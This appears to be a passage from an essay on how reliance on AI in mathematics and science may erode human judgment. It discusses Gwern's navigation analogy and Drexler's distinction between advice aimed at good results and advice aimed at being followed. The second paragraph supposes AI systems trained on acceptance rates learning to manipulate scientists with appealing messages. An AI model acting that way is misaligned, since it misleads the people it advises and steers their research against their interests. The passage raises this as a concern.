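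People who go back to the machine every time may gradually lose the ability to judge what it tells them. Gwern compares this to drivers who follow navigation systems and stop learning the roads. Research students learn which questions are worth asking partly by working on easier ones, and machines can now solve many of those. Fewer people in a field could then be able to tell which theorems matter, even as the number of theorems grows.

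Machines could also explain their results, suggest questions and predict which ones people would find worthwhile. This would save a lot of time but give machines influence over what people investigate. Drexler distinguishes advice designed to get good results if people follow it from advice designed to get people to follow it. Only the second aim rewards manipulation. However, he warns that competition may favour systems with appealing messages. A company that measures success by how often scientists accept its system's suggestions would be training the system to produce such messages.

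People can ask for a concept they don't have, because a question can be much more general than its answer. A mathematician could ask which new definition would shorten the most proofs in number theory, and a program could return one that nobody had thought of. In a community with no idea of truth, someone could still ask why certain speakers' reports keep conflicting with instrument readings. The machine would not need goals about the world to answer. The person would have to notice that the answer also applied to proofs, promises and her own beliefs, and she might not, since she had asked only about a few unreliable speakers.
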